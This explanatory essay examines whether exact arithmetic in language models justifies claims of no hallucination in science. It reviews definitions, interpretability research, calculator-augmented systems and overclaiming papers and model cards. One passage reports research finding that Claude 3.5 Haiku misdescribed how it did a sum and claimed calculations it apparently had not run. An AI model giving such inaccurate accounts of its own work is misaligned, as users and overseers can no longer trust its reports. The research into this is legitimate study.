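# Can exact arithmetic justify the claim that an AI model does not hallucinate in scientific use?

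## What do "exact" and "hallucination" mean, and what does the argument assume?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train them on very large collections of text. Scientists use these models to summarise papers, write analysis code and work through calculations. The models have long been known to get sums wrong and to hallucinate, which means they produce plausible statements that are false or that no source supports.

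Some developers and authors argue that a model which computes exactly will stop hallucinating, and that scientists can then trust it. Whether this follows depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, because people use "exact" for several different properties and researchers disagree about which mistakes are hallucinations.

### How a language model writes a sum

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token it could add next. The software then picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the likeliest (a setting called temperature 0), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

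The same loop runs when the text is "36 + 59 =". The model writes 95 if 95 is the most likely continuation. No step in the loop passes the two numbers to an addition routine.

The answer is still more than a blind guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it did this sum and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit. The model learned this method in training, and nobody designed it. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what they had seen inside it. When asked for the cosine of a large number, a harder problem, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*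 (2026) states that the field still lacks a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. So nobody can inspect the model's method and confirm that it works for every pair of numbers, as an engineer can with the circuit in a pocket calculator.

Alternatively, the model writes out the expression, a calculator or a program evaluates it, and the software inserts the result into the text. The digits are then as reliable as the program, but the model still decides which expression to send and what to write about the result.

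### What "exact" means

Exact arithmetic is computation whose result equals the true mathematical result in every digit, over a stated set of operations and numbers. A claim of exactness is incomplete without that set. For example, a tester can check the claim "exact when adding whole numbers of up to 20 digits". A test can establish exactness only over its tested range, meaning the operations, number sizes and prompt formats it covered.

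High accuracy is a weaker property than exactness. If a model gets 99.9% of multiplications right and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets every step right in a chain of 1,000 multiplications is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) distinguishes statistical learning, the usual way of building AI systems, from exact learning, which aims at correctness on every input. It argues that engineering, mathematics and science need exact learning.

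A model that is rarely wrong can still be wrong on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some sets of correct answers, every possible language model fails on infinitely many inputs. It also proves that good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can push the probability of failure as close to zero as one likes. These results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a model that fails on every addition of numbers longer than 1,000 digits is wrong about infinitely many sums, but most users would never meet one of them. Such a model may be exact over the numbers people type without being exact over all whole numbers.

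Determinism means giving the same output every time for the same input. A model that always answers 54 to 7 × 8 is deterministic, but wrong. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrated that language models often are not deterministic even at temperature 0, a setting that should make them so. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The number of requests the server was handling changed the order in which the hardware added up the model's internal numbers, which changed the rounding. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. If the most likely birthplace had been false, the model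 would have repeated it in all 1,000 texts.

Numerical precision is the number of digits a computer keeps for each value. Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds most results. In a three-digit example from Thinking Machines, 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, but the machine stores 1250. More digits shrink the rounding error but do not remove it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that 1.00012 becomes 1.0 in two common 16-bit formats, while a 32-bit format stores it with an error of about 0.00000004.

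They also ran models on 12 combinations of hardware and server settings, always taking the most likely token. For one small reasoning model, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a 16-bit format and did not vary in a 32-bit one. The set has only 30 problems, so two or three answers account for a swing of that size. The extra precision made the score steadier but did not make the answers right, since the precision of a model's internal numbers is separate from the digits it writes. A model whose internal numbers are rounded can still write a correct sum, provided the right token remains the most likely.

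### What "hallucination" means

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as true, that is either false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. The definition has two parts because a statement can be checked against the world or against a text the user supplied, and these can disagree. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

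The test for "hallucination" has shifted from whether a source supports the output towards whether the output is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the term spread to factual errors in general.

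The technical vocabulary has not settled either. Most authors call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the supplied text. "Extrinsic" at first described a statement that could not be verified from that text, but Kalai and colleagues use it for one that contradicts the training data or reality. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the terms factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the user's input and with the rest of the answer).

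*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the input, whether or not it is factually correct. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with everything the model had access to. Now suppose a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. The answer "Paris" matches the real location, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

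These choices decide what a test measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. A hallucination rate, the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, is therefore meaningful only when its test set, grading rule and denominator are stated. Liu and colleagues ask testers to specify the reference world that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is judged false. A claim judged "unknown" does not count, which is too lenient for scientific work because readers of a paper also need protection from invented measurements that nobody can check. The broader definition includes the word "unsupported" to cover such claims.

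A wrong sum would count as a hallucination under most of these definitions, though in different categories. Huang and colleagues include a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. They class it as a faithfulness hallucination because the last step is inconsistent with the one before. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, list "calculation error" as a type of extrinsic hallucination because outside tools can expose it. Suzuki and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output outside the set of acceptable answers, which includes every wrong sum. Kalai and colleagues write that "not all errors are hallucinations", but one of their examples is close to arithmetic. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, a model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

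Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the narrower term "confabulations" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They treat systematic reasoning failures separately, so a model that makes the same multiplication mistake every time does not confabulate by their definition.

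On the broad definition, a wrong sum that a model presents as true is a hallucination. The argument from exact arithmetic is therefore partly right, because a model that stops making such mistakes hallucinates less. The argument fails when someone tests only sums, finds no errors, and reports that the model does not hallucinate in the broad sense.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

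1. The model made no errors on the arithmetic in the test.
2. So it makes no errors on any arithmetic.
3. So it makes no computational errors in scientific work.
4. So it does not hallucinate in scientific work.

Step 1 reports a measurement and relies least on assumptions. It assumes that the grader compared every digit, that the model had not seen the test questions and their answers in training, and that the system in use is the one that was tested. The last assumption can fail without users noticing if a developer switches off a calculator tool or runs the model on different hardware, where the rounding differences that Yuan and colleagues measured can change an answer.

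Step 2 generalises from a finite test to an unlimited set of problems. It assumes length generalisation, which means staying correct on numbers longer than those seen in training. It also assumes that the model stays correct on new operations and wording, so that a model which adds "36 + 59" correctly will also add two figures from a paragraph about soil samples. The phrase "any arithmetic" also needs clarifying, since 1 ÷ 3 has no last decimal digit and its exact answer has to be a fraction. Someone can support step 2 for an ordinary program by proving that the code is correct, but for a method that a model learned in training, the support is extrapolation from the test.

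Step 3 assumes that computational errors in science are arithmetic errors. It takes for granted that the model has already chosen the right formula, read the right column and converted the units. If a chemist needs a concentration in grams per litre and the model works in milligrams without converting, the answer will be wrong by a factor of a thousand even if the multiplication is exact.

Step 4 assumes the most, because it goes beyond computation. It requires either that every hallucination in scientific work is a computational error, or that getting arithmetic right changes how the model behaves on everything else, an effect known as transfer. The first is hard to reconcile with simple cases. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The task involved no calculation, and neither does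 inventing a reference or misreporting a finding. Experiments can settle whether transfer occurs, but an arithmetic score alone is not evidence for or against it.

A reader can accept any of these steps and reject the next. In particular, a model could satisfy steps 1 to 3 and still fail step 4.

### Necessary and sufficient

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its similarity to a true statement, that exactness can be *necessary* for reliable output. But even if output fails without exactness, it does not follow that exactness is *sufficient* to make it reliable.

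Suppose a chemist asks a model for the average yield of three runs of a reaction, and the paper gives 71%, 74% and 80%. A model that answers 76% instead of 75% has made an arithmetic error, even if it read the paper correctly. Suppose instead that the paper reports only the first two runs, and the model makes up the 80% before averaging. The arithmetic is still exact, but the reported average is a hallucination. The model lacked numerical restraint, which means not producing a number when nothing in the input supports one.

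Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It has a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system does not support step 4, because the calculator is not what prevents hallucination. If the system had to answer every question, it would have to invent answers to those outside its database, such as people's birthdays, even with a working calculator. Without the calculator, it would reply "I don't know" to 3 + 8, which would make it less useful but would not make it hallucinate.

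## Who has claimed that exact computation removes hallucination, and what did they test?

Two papers first posted in January 2026 and an undated model card (a developer's page describing a model) claim that exact computation will reduce or end some kinds of hallucination. One paper changes the numbers a network uses in its internal calculations, and the other changes how a network reads digits. The model card describes a system that sends its equations to an algebra program. None of the three measured how often a model makes false statements, with or without the change. A University of Toronto announcement from September 2026 makes a similar claim but does not base it on arithmetic.

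### Rounding inside the network

*From Fuzzy to Exact* (Ren, 2026) attributes many "logical hallucinations" to rounding in a language model's arithmetic. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and rounds. Ren argues that small rounding errors build up until the list that represents one concept drifts towards another, and the model continues its reasoning from the wrong concept. As a remedy, Ren proposes a design named Halo, in which the network calculates with fractions.

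In the October 2026 version of the paper, Halo works as follows.

1. The system stores every number as a fraction of two whole numbers, such as 1/3. Adding, multiplying or dividing fractions gives another fraction, so these operations need no rounding.
2. Some operations in a standard model have results that no fraction can express. Halo drops the one that needs a square root. It replaces the exponential function with a finite sum, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on up to a chosen term.
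3. Fractions get longer as the calculation proceeds. When one approaches 4,096 bits, a step named the Micro-Ring replaces it with a shorter fraction close to it and keeps track of how large the error could be.
4. Every 8 to 32 layers, a step named the Macro-Ring replaces the whole list of numbers with the closest entry in a learned codebook. If the possible error is too large to tell which entry is closest, the system repeats the calculation with longer fractions.
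5. After the last layer, the system converts the result to floating-point numbers and computes the probabilities of the next token in the usual way.

Halo is therefore only partly exact. Step 2 evaluates an approximation exactly, step 3 rounds, and step 5 returns to the number format that Ren blames for hallucination. Training also uses 16-bit floating-point numbers to calculate how to adjust the model.

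The check in step 4 guarantees that Halo picks the codebook entry that the same network would pick with unlimited precision. Ren concludes that every reasoning step becomes an "error-free, verifiable deduction", but this does not follow. If a network has learned that a paper appeared in 2019 when it appeared in 2021, the check confirms only that the network computes 2019.

Elsewhere Ren claims less, calling exactness a "prerequisite" for faithfulness and for very long chains of reasoning. A Halo model could meet this condition and still invent references. Ordinary use doesn't require exactness either, because models that run on 16-bit arithmetic already answer many questions correctly. Ren also acknowledges that some uncertainty would remain without rounding noise, and describes it as "purely data-driven". A model that never learned an author's birthday has this kind of uncertainty.

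### What the Halo simulations measured

Ren ran numerical simulations instead of testing a language model, on the grounds that tests in natural language are too noisy to verify the theory. The chip that would run Halo efficiently also exists only in simulation.

One experiment evaluates (x − 2)⁴⁰ at x = 2.01001 after multiplying the expression out. The true value is positive, about 10⁻⁸⁰, but the separate terms are as large as 10²⁴ and almost cancel. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gave about −9 million. A 128-bit format was much closer, at −3.2 × 10⁻¹¹, but still had the wrong sign. Fractions gave the right answer. Ren treats the sign as a stand-in for a decision inside a network, where a small error could lead the model to the wrong conclusion. The error depends on how the programmer writes the formula. A program that subtracts 2 first and then takes the 40th power gets the right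 sign in 64-bit arithmetic.

Another experiment uses the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. With a starting value of 0.2, the 16-bit results diverged from the true values within 10 steps and the 32-bit results after about 20. According to Ren, Halo follows the true path "indefinitely", while "existing LLMs hallucinate almost immediately" when a chain of reasoning becomes this sensitive. But the experiment compared number formats on a formula and did not test any language model.

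The claim of "indefinitely" cannot be right either. Starting from 1/5, the first two steps give 16/25 and 576/625. Each step squares the denominator, and the fraction never simplifies, so by step 11 the denominator needs more than 4,096 bits. By step 50, where the paper's settings place the first Macro-Ring reset, storing it would take about 330 terabytes. Halo therefore has to round, after which the error roughly doubles at each step, as it does in every other format. Rounding at 4,096 bits would keep the calculation accurate for a few thousand steps.

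The logistic map also exposes a weakness in the proof that Halo's memory use stays bounded. An earlier version of the paper assumed, without saying so, that each layer adds a fixed number of bits. The October version states the assumption and says the theorem would be "vacuous" without it. In the logistic map the number of bits doubles at every step, so the assumption holds there only if the Micro-Ring rounds.

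The remaining simulations also tested numerical behavior. Ren measured how well information survives thousands of matrix multiplications and how fast rounding errors grow in layers as wide as those of a 600-billion-parameter model. The errors grew faster in the wider layers. When Ren tested Halo's parts, fractions grew past 4,096 bits within 15 layers without either ring, and values drifted after about 500 steps with only the Micro-Ring.

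The earlier version also claimed that exactness would let a model explore 10⁶⁰ possible molecules without being misled by "numerical artifacts". The October version omits this passage from its discussion and conclusion, and neither version includes a chemistry experiment.

### Would exact arithmetic stop an invented date?

Thinking Machines found that rounding changes what models write, for example about Richard Feynman's birthplace. Rounding could therefore also contribute to invented dates and citations. We can judge how large that contribution could be from how a model chooses each token.

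A model gives every candidate token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If rounding shifts each score by at most ε, it can change which token comes first only if the top two scores are within 2ε of each other. If ε is 0.01, the probabilities of the two tokens must be within about 2% of each other.

Near-ties in probability are common when a model has not learned the answer. Suppose it has learned nothing about an author's birthday and spreads its probability almost evenly over the 365 days of the year. Rounding may then decide whether it outputs 3 March or 9 October. With exact arithmetic, the model would output the same date every time, but that date would have only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

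Invented citations are even harder to explain by rounding. They typically have a believable author, a fitting title and a real journal. A model that has learned what citations look like tends to produce such combinations, but rounding errors do not. At most, rounding determines which of several invented citations appears when the model already gives them about equal probability.

Ren's theory also ties errors to the length of a calculation. If an error grows at rate λ per step, a calculation stays reliable for about (1/λ) × ln(d/ε) steps, where d is the distance to the nearest wrong decision and ε is now the initial rounding error. This fits the logistic map reasonably well. Its errors double at each step, so the 16 extra bits of precision in the 32-bit format should add about 16 steps, but Ren found roughly 10. For neural networks, Ren offers the formula as a motivating model and concedes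 that it is not a theorem.

In an ordinary language model, each calculation passes through only the model's layers, usually a few dozen, before the model writes a token. Writing the token removes most of the accumulated error, because the next calculation starts from the token itself rather than a slightly shifted copy. Ren likewise describes the choice of a token as a Macro-Ring reset. A thousand-word answer is therefore a poor match for a thousand steps of the logistic map. The theory would better suit any experimental model that reasons through many internal steps without writing anything down.

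Rounding affected the mathematics scores that Yuan and colleagues measured because it can change a single token, and one changed token can alter the rest of a long answer.

Researchers could test the rounding hypothesis directly by running one model in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, with random sampling switched off, on questions about dates and references. If rounding is the main cause of the inventions, three things should happen:

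- the number of invented dates and references falls as precision rises;
- at low precision, false answers differ from one machine to another;
- rounding turns true answers into false ones more often than the reverse.

If the model lacks the facts, higher precision will make its false answers more repeatable but leave their number about the same. Ren did not run this test, which doesn't need Halo or a new chip, since anyone can change the number format of a model whose weights are public.

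### Numbers beyond 10¹⁶

The second paper, *The Float Wall and the Physics Pantheon* (Jeon, 2026), starts from a limit of the standard 64-bit floating-point format, which can store every whole number only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Above that, some neighbouring numbers share a stored value, so a program using this format cannot distinguish 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ + 1. The paper calls this limit the Float Wall and argues that physics and mathematics need models whose rules hold for numbers of any size. By this standard, a model that is 99.8% accurate at checking whether a² + b² = c² has failed.

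The "30-Billion" in the subtitle's "30-Billion Scale Benchmark" is the number of data samples, not model parameters. Ten billion samples come from number theory and 20 billion from 20 laws of physics. A number theory sample consists of three whole numbers, and the model must judge whether they satisfy a² + b² = c². A physics sample might contain two masses, a distance and a gravitational force, and the model must judge whether the force is correct. Jeon created the false samples with 98 kinds of deliberate error, such as adding 1 to a number or confusing seconds with minutes.

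Jeon compared two models built from decision trees with NumberNet, a small neural network that reads each number one digit at a time, starting from the units. NumberNet outputs the probability that a sample is valid. It writes no sentences and, in this task, no sums, so the benchmark cannot detect hallucinations in text.

The tree models dropped to 50% accuracy, which is chance level, on numbers above 10²⁰. The test of NumberNet was far smaller than the title suggests. Jeon trained a reduced version on 2,000 samples built from values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on samples built from n = 10⁵⁰. Jeon writes that this "confirms the fundamental property" of the design but gives no accuracy figure for the large numbers.

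A perfect score would not have shown that the network was doing the arithmetic, because the demonstration allows a shortcut. All its valid triples come from one formula, with a = 2n + 1, b = 2n(n + 1) and c = b + 1, so a and c are always odd and b is always even, as in 3, 4, 5. The false triples are off by one, which turns an odd number even or an even number odd. A network could therefore sort the samples perfectly at any size by checking whether the last digits are odd or even, without squaring anything.

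Exact arithmetic also does not correct wrong inputs, as the physics data show. Jeon generated them with 80-digit arithmetic and lists the gravitational constant as an exact value, 6.6743015 × 10⁻¹¹. The internationally recommended value is 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹, with an uncertainty of 15 in the last two digits. The final "15" in the dataset appears to be this uncertainty, attached to the number by mistake. The error is a hundred times smaller than the uncertainty, so it does little harm here.

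Jeon also plans to have a trained network rediscover physical constants without human hints. As of the March 2026 version, this pipeline still lacked the fully trained physics model it needs.

Near the end of the paper, Jeon argues that language models "hallucinate" logic because they treat numbers like words. Jeon predicts that building NumberNet's way of reading digits into a language model, and penalising the model for accepting false samples, would produce "absolute zero-hallucination arithmetic and physics extrapolation". Jeon did not build such a model. The prediction also covers only arithmetic and physics, so quoting just "zero-hallucination" would overstate it.

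### How two model cards word their claims

The model card for *Axiom*, a mathematics system on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, opens with the slogan "Zero Hallucinations. 100% Deterministic Mathematical Precision." Axiom uses a neural network to classify an equation by problem type, then solves it with SymPy, an algebra program.

The card gives four example queries to support the slogan, but no test results. Three of the examples are differential equations with correct solutions, and the fourth is "Tell me about yourself". SymPy's algebra is reliable, but the neural network can pass it the wrong problem. If a user enters y″ + 4y = x² and the network passes on y′ + 4y = x², SymPy will return a correct solution to the wrong equation. The card's diagram labels the output a "100% Verified Response", but none of the steps it describes compares the equation SymPy solved with the one the user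 entered. To support the slogan, the developer would at least have to report how often the network passes on the right problem.

ConeML, by contrast, claims results for its small arithmetic language model only on the prompt formats it documents. The model has 810 million parameters and answered 1,093 of 1,116 questions correctly (97.9%) across one-digit addition, one-digit multiplication, addition with carrying and subtraction with borrowing. ConeML states on the model card that this is "not a claim of 97.9% general arithmetic accuracy".

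The limit matters because the model was less accurate on the other tasks reported in the card. It scored 83.6% when multiplying a two-digit number by a one-digit number, 18.0% when finding a missing factor, and 5.0% on 200 school word problems from GSM8K, a standard test. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 3.5% on those word problems. A compressed version, run with different software, scored 92.6% on addition with carrying, against 96.8% for the original, so a user who downloads the compressed file cannot rely on the headline figure.

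ConeML tested abstention separately from arithmetic. In one test, the model refused all 17 prompts it was supposed to refuse, but it refused only 11 of 17 under the settings used to compare it with other models. In that comparison, a sister model refused 13 and scored lower on mixed arithmetic (72.0% against 75.6%). A difference of two prompts is too small to show that better arithmetic makes a model less cautious, but the result gives no sign that it makes a model more cautious.

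According to the card, the model refused all six factual questions in the first test, and ConeML never evaluated it for factual answers. Refusal prevents false answers here, as it does in the system that Kalai and colleagues describe.

### One concept per neuron

In September 2026 the Acceleration Consortium, a research network based at the University of Toronto, announced an AI architecture with "the potential to eliminate AI hallucinations". It comes from the Clean Energy Lab of Oleksandr Voznyy, who works on materials and chemistry. Voznyy says standard models store dozens of concepts in the same artificial neuron and then mix them up. His lab's method gives each neuron exactly one concept, a property called monosemanticity. If the data do not support a concept, its neuron shuts off, which Voznyy describes as "physically preventing the model from hallucinating made-up details".

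Most false statements combine concepts that are clear on their own. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false, since she was born in Warsaw, but Curie, birth and Paris are all well-supported concepts, and she did live in Paris. A model that keeps these concepts in separate neurons can still match the wrong city to her birth.

Voznyy's second explanation for hallucination is that training rewards language models for sounding fluent rather than for being factually precise. If so, a model with one concept per neuron would still learn to guess fluently unless the lab also changed what training rewards.

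A more plausible benefit is diagnosis. If each neuron has a single meaning, engineers might trace a false medical recommendation to the neuron responsible and switch that neuron off, as Voznyy proposes, but they would first have to notice that the recommendation was false.

The lab is seeking a patent. Voznyy says its models are up to 100 times smaller and faster than standard ones. The lab is applying the method to blood tests for chronic fatigue syndrome and to simulations of atoms, where datasets are often small and noisy. Better predictions from such data would not show that a language model invents fewer facts. Voznyy calls even a 5% hallucination rate "a dangerous liability" in medicine, law and research, but the announcement gives no rate for the lab's own models.

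## How is a model made exact at arithmetic, and how far does the exactness reach?

The three ways to make a language model's arithmetic more exact are to train the procedure into its weights, to build a calculator into it, and to let it call an outside calculator or program. Even with a calculator, the model usually still predicts which operation and numbers to send.

### Training the procedure into the weights

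A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns text into token probabilities. A developer can teach a model arithmetic by adjusting these weights, using many solved problems such as "36 + 59 = 95". Training software compares the model's predictions with the correct answers and changes the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The examples can include written working, so that the model learns to produce intermediate steps before the answer.

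Nothing in this route is exact by construction, because the model predicts the operation, the operands (the numbers to combine), every digit of the answer and where the answer ends. Calculating with fractions inside the network, as Ren proposes, would remove rounding, but the model would still predict all of these. Even so, a trained model may be right on every problem anyone tries. Whether it would also be right on the others depends on the method it has learned, which researchers can study in models whose weights are public.

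### Two accounts of learned arithmetic

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number a as a point on a kind of helix. One coordinate is a itself. The others are pairs, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), that repeat every T numbers, with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100.

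Adding then amounts to turning the dials. For 36 + 59, the 10-dial starts at 6 and turns by 9 places, which brings it to 5, the last digit of the answer. The 100-dial starts at 36 and turns by 59, which brings it to 95. The sum could be 95 or 195, and the coordinate that tracks size can show which is correct. The two paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku split the calculation in much the same way.

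The researchers traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Parts of layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the position where the answer will appear, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer token. To check that the model uses the helix, they replaced its internal state for one number with the fitted helix. At the best layer, the replacement had about 86% of the original state's effect on the answer. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices into one.

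Turning dials would give the right answer for every pair if a model did it perfectly, but none of the three models Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did. Across all 10,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and all three did worse when the numbers were larger. In GPT-J, the coordinate that tracks size also jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Success below 100 is therefore weak evidence about sums above it, even for a model known to use this method.

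Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". They examined four models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and traced most of the behaviour to individual neurons that respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the scores of many candidate answers, and the model outputs 158 because its total score is the highest.

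In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less.

On the problems the model got wrong, its neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker than on the ones it got right, so a wrong answer could receive more support. The initial suspicion was that too few rules might apply to the problems it got wrong, but those problems had more matching neurons on average.

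This account gives little reason to trust the model on untested inputs. In column addition, the same few digit rules handle every sum, so a person who has mastered them can add numbers they have never seen. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics uses a different mix of neurons for 227 − 68 than for 226 − 68, so a right answer to one does not guarantee a right answer to the other. The finding applies to models that read several digits as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the column method.

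The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number is both a rule and part of a dial. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, put the geometric account through stricter tests, using the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark. For quantities such as the carry or the last digit, they tested four things:

- whether they could read the quantity from the model's internal state;
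- whether it formed a definite shape there;
- whether the shape belonged to that quantity and not to a related one;
- whether the model's output depended on the shape.

Only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and data processing passed all four tests. The best-supported shapes were a doughnut-like surface and a helix whose radius changes with the number, which refines the earlier account. The team analysed only problems the models had answered correctly, so the results do not explain errors.

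### Building a calculator into the model

*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues, 2024) connects a language model to a symbolic calculator named OccamNet without changing the model's weights. Before the model writes each token, the system does the following.

1. A small trained network reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model has computed for the current token. From these it selects one of ten operations, such as addition, division or square root.
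2. A text parser collects the most recent numbers in the text. The network in step 1 also selects which of them go into the operation.
3. OccamNet computes the result.
4. A second trained network, the switch, reads the hidden states and decides whether the system writes OccamNet's result or the language model's own next token.

Given a story with 6 apples and 7 apples and a question about the total, the system should select addition, use 6 and 7 as the inputs, and write 13. If 2 apples are then eaten, it should select subtraction and write 11.

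Only step 3 is exact by construction, and only for operations whose results the computer can store in full. The parser copies digits reliably, but the most recent numbers may not be the relevant ones. The model predicts whether to use the calculator, which operation to apply and which of the available numbers to use.

The system, built on Llama 3 8B, made no errors on 9,000 single calculations, including the four basic operations on seven-digit numbers. The grading rule accepted any number in the output that agreed with the right answer to between two and five decimal places. Sums and products of whole numbers therefore had to be right in every digit, but logarithms and square roots only had to be close approximations.

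The predicted parts became less reliable on harder tasks. A version that could combine up to three operations in one step scored 99.9% on problems with one operation, 98.2% on those with two and 96.1% on those with three. OccamNet does not add less accurately in longer expressions, so the extra errors presumably came from choosing the wrong expression. On two sets of school word problems, the main system did worse than the language model did without a calculator. Dugan and colleagues attribute this to the switch, which sometimes turned on the calculator at the wrong moment in text unlike its training examples. The language model also sometimes wrote extra digits after OccamNet's result. To prevent this, the researchers made the system add a paragraph break and a full stop after every calculated number.

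The Integrated Gated Calculator relies more on the network. In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) placed it after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Once the user's question is complete, a trained input network reads the model's internal state and predicts the operator and each digit of both operands. A fixed program calculates the result from the most probable operator and digits. A trained output network then adjusts the model's internal state for the tokens that follow, and the model writes the answer by predicting tokens as usual.

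Here the calculation is exact, but the input and output digits are both predictions. On BIG-bench Arithmetic, a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, the system scored 99% on addition, subtraction and multiplication and 98% on division. The calculator clearly helped, since an ordinary add-on of the same size, trained on the same data, scored only 22% on multiplication, but the system still got one in every 50 to 100 answers wrong.

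Dietz and Klakow attribute the lower score on division to the random numbers in their training data, which were chosen by a different method from those in the benchmark. The system can also only handle numbers up to a maximum length, which developers must set before training. The study did not cover word problems.

### Calling an external tool

The most flexible method is to have the model write an expression or short program and have separate software run it. The software can be a calculator, an algebra program such as SymPy, or a programming language.

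Which calculations are exact depends on the tool. Python, a common choice, handles whole numbers of any length exactly, but its standard floating-point arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2. The model still predicts whether to call the tool, what input to give it and how to report the result.

Two of these predictions failed in *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly. In Dugan and colleagues' earlier test, GPT-4o with a code tool got 3 of 1,800 single calculations wrong.

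Those problems stated the operation and the numbers. Most questions in practice do not, so translating them into a calculation is the harder part. Mohsenvand (2026) measured this step separately in *Sketchpad*. Sketchpad is a small model that performs written arithmetic on a digital sheet, and one version can call the sheet during a conversation. In a test with unfamiliar wording, this version made 98.9% of the calls it should have made, and 99.4% of its calls were appropriate. It wrote the correct calculation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. For about 7% of word problems, it therefore gave an exact answer to the wrong calculation.

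Access to exact arithmetic did not make the model better at word problems either. On 1,069 problems from GSM8K, the conversational version scored 49.1%, while the model it started from scored 54.9% without the sheet. On the 619 problems where the conversational version used the sheet, it solved 327 and the original model solved 368. Mohsenvand attributes the lower scores to weaker multi-step reasoning after the extra training.

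### Longer numbers and other formats

Models have improved quickly at arithmetic without tools, so older scores are a poor guide to current ones. In Dugan and colleagues' 2024 test, GPT-4o got none of its seven-digit multiplications right. In October 2025, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* found that models answering with little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition but still very poor at multiplication and division. They improved when they could reason at length, but then used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

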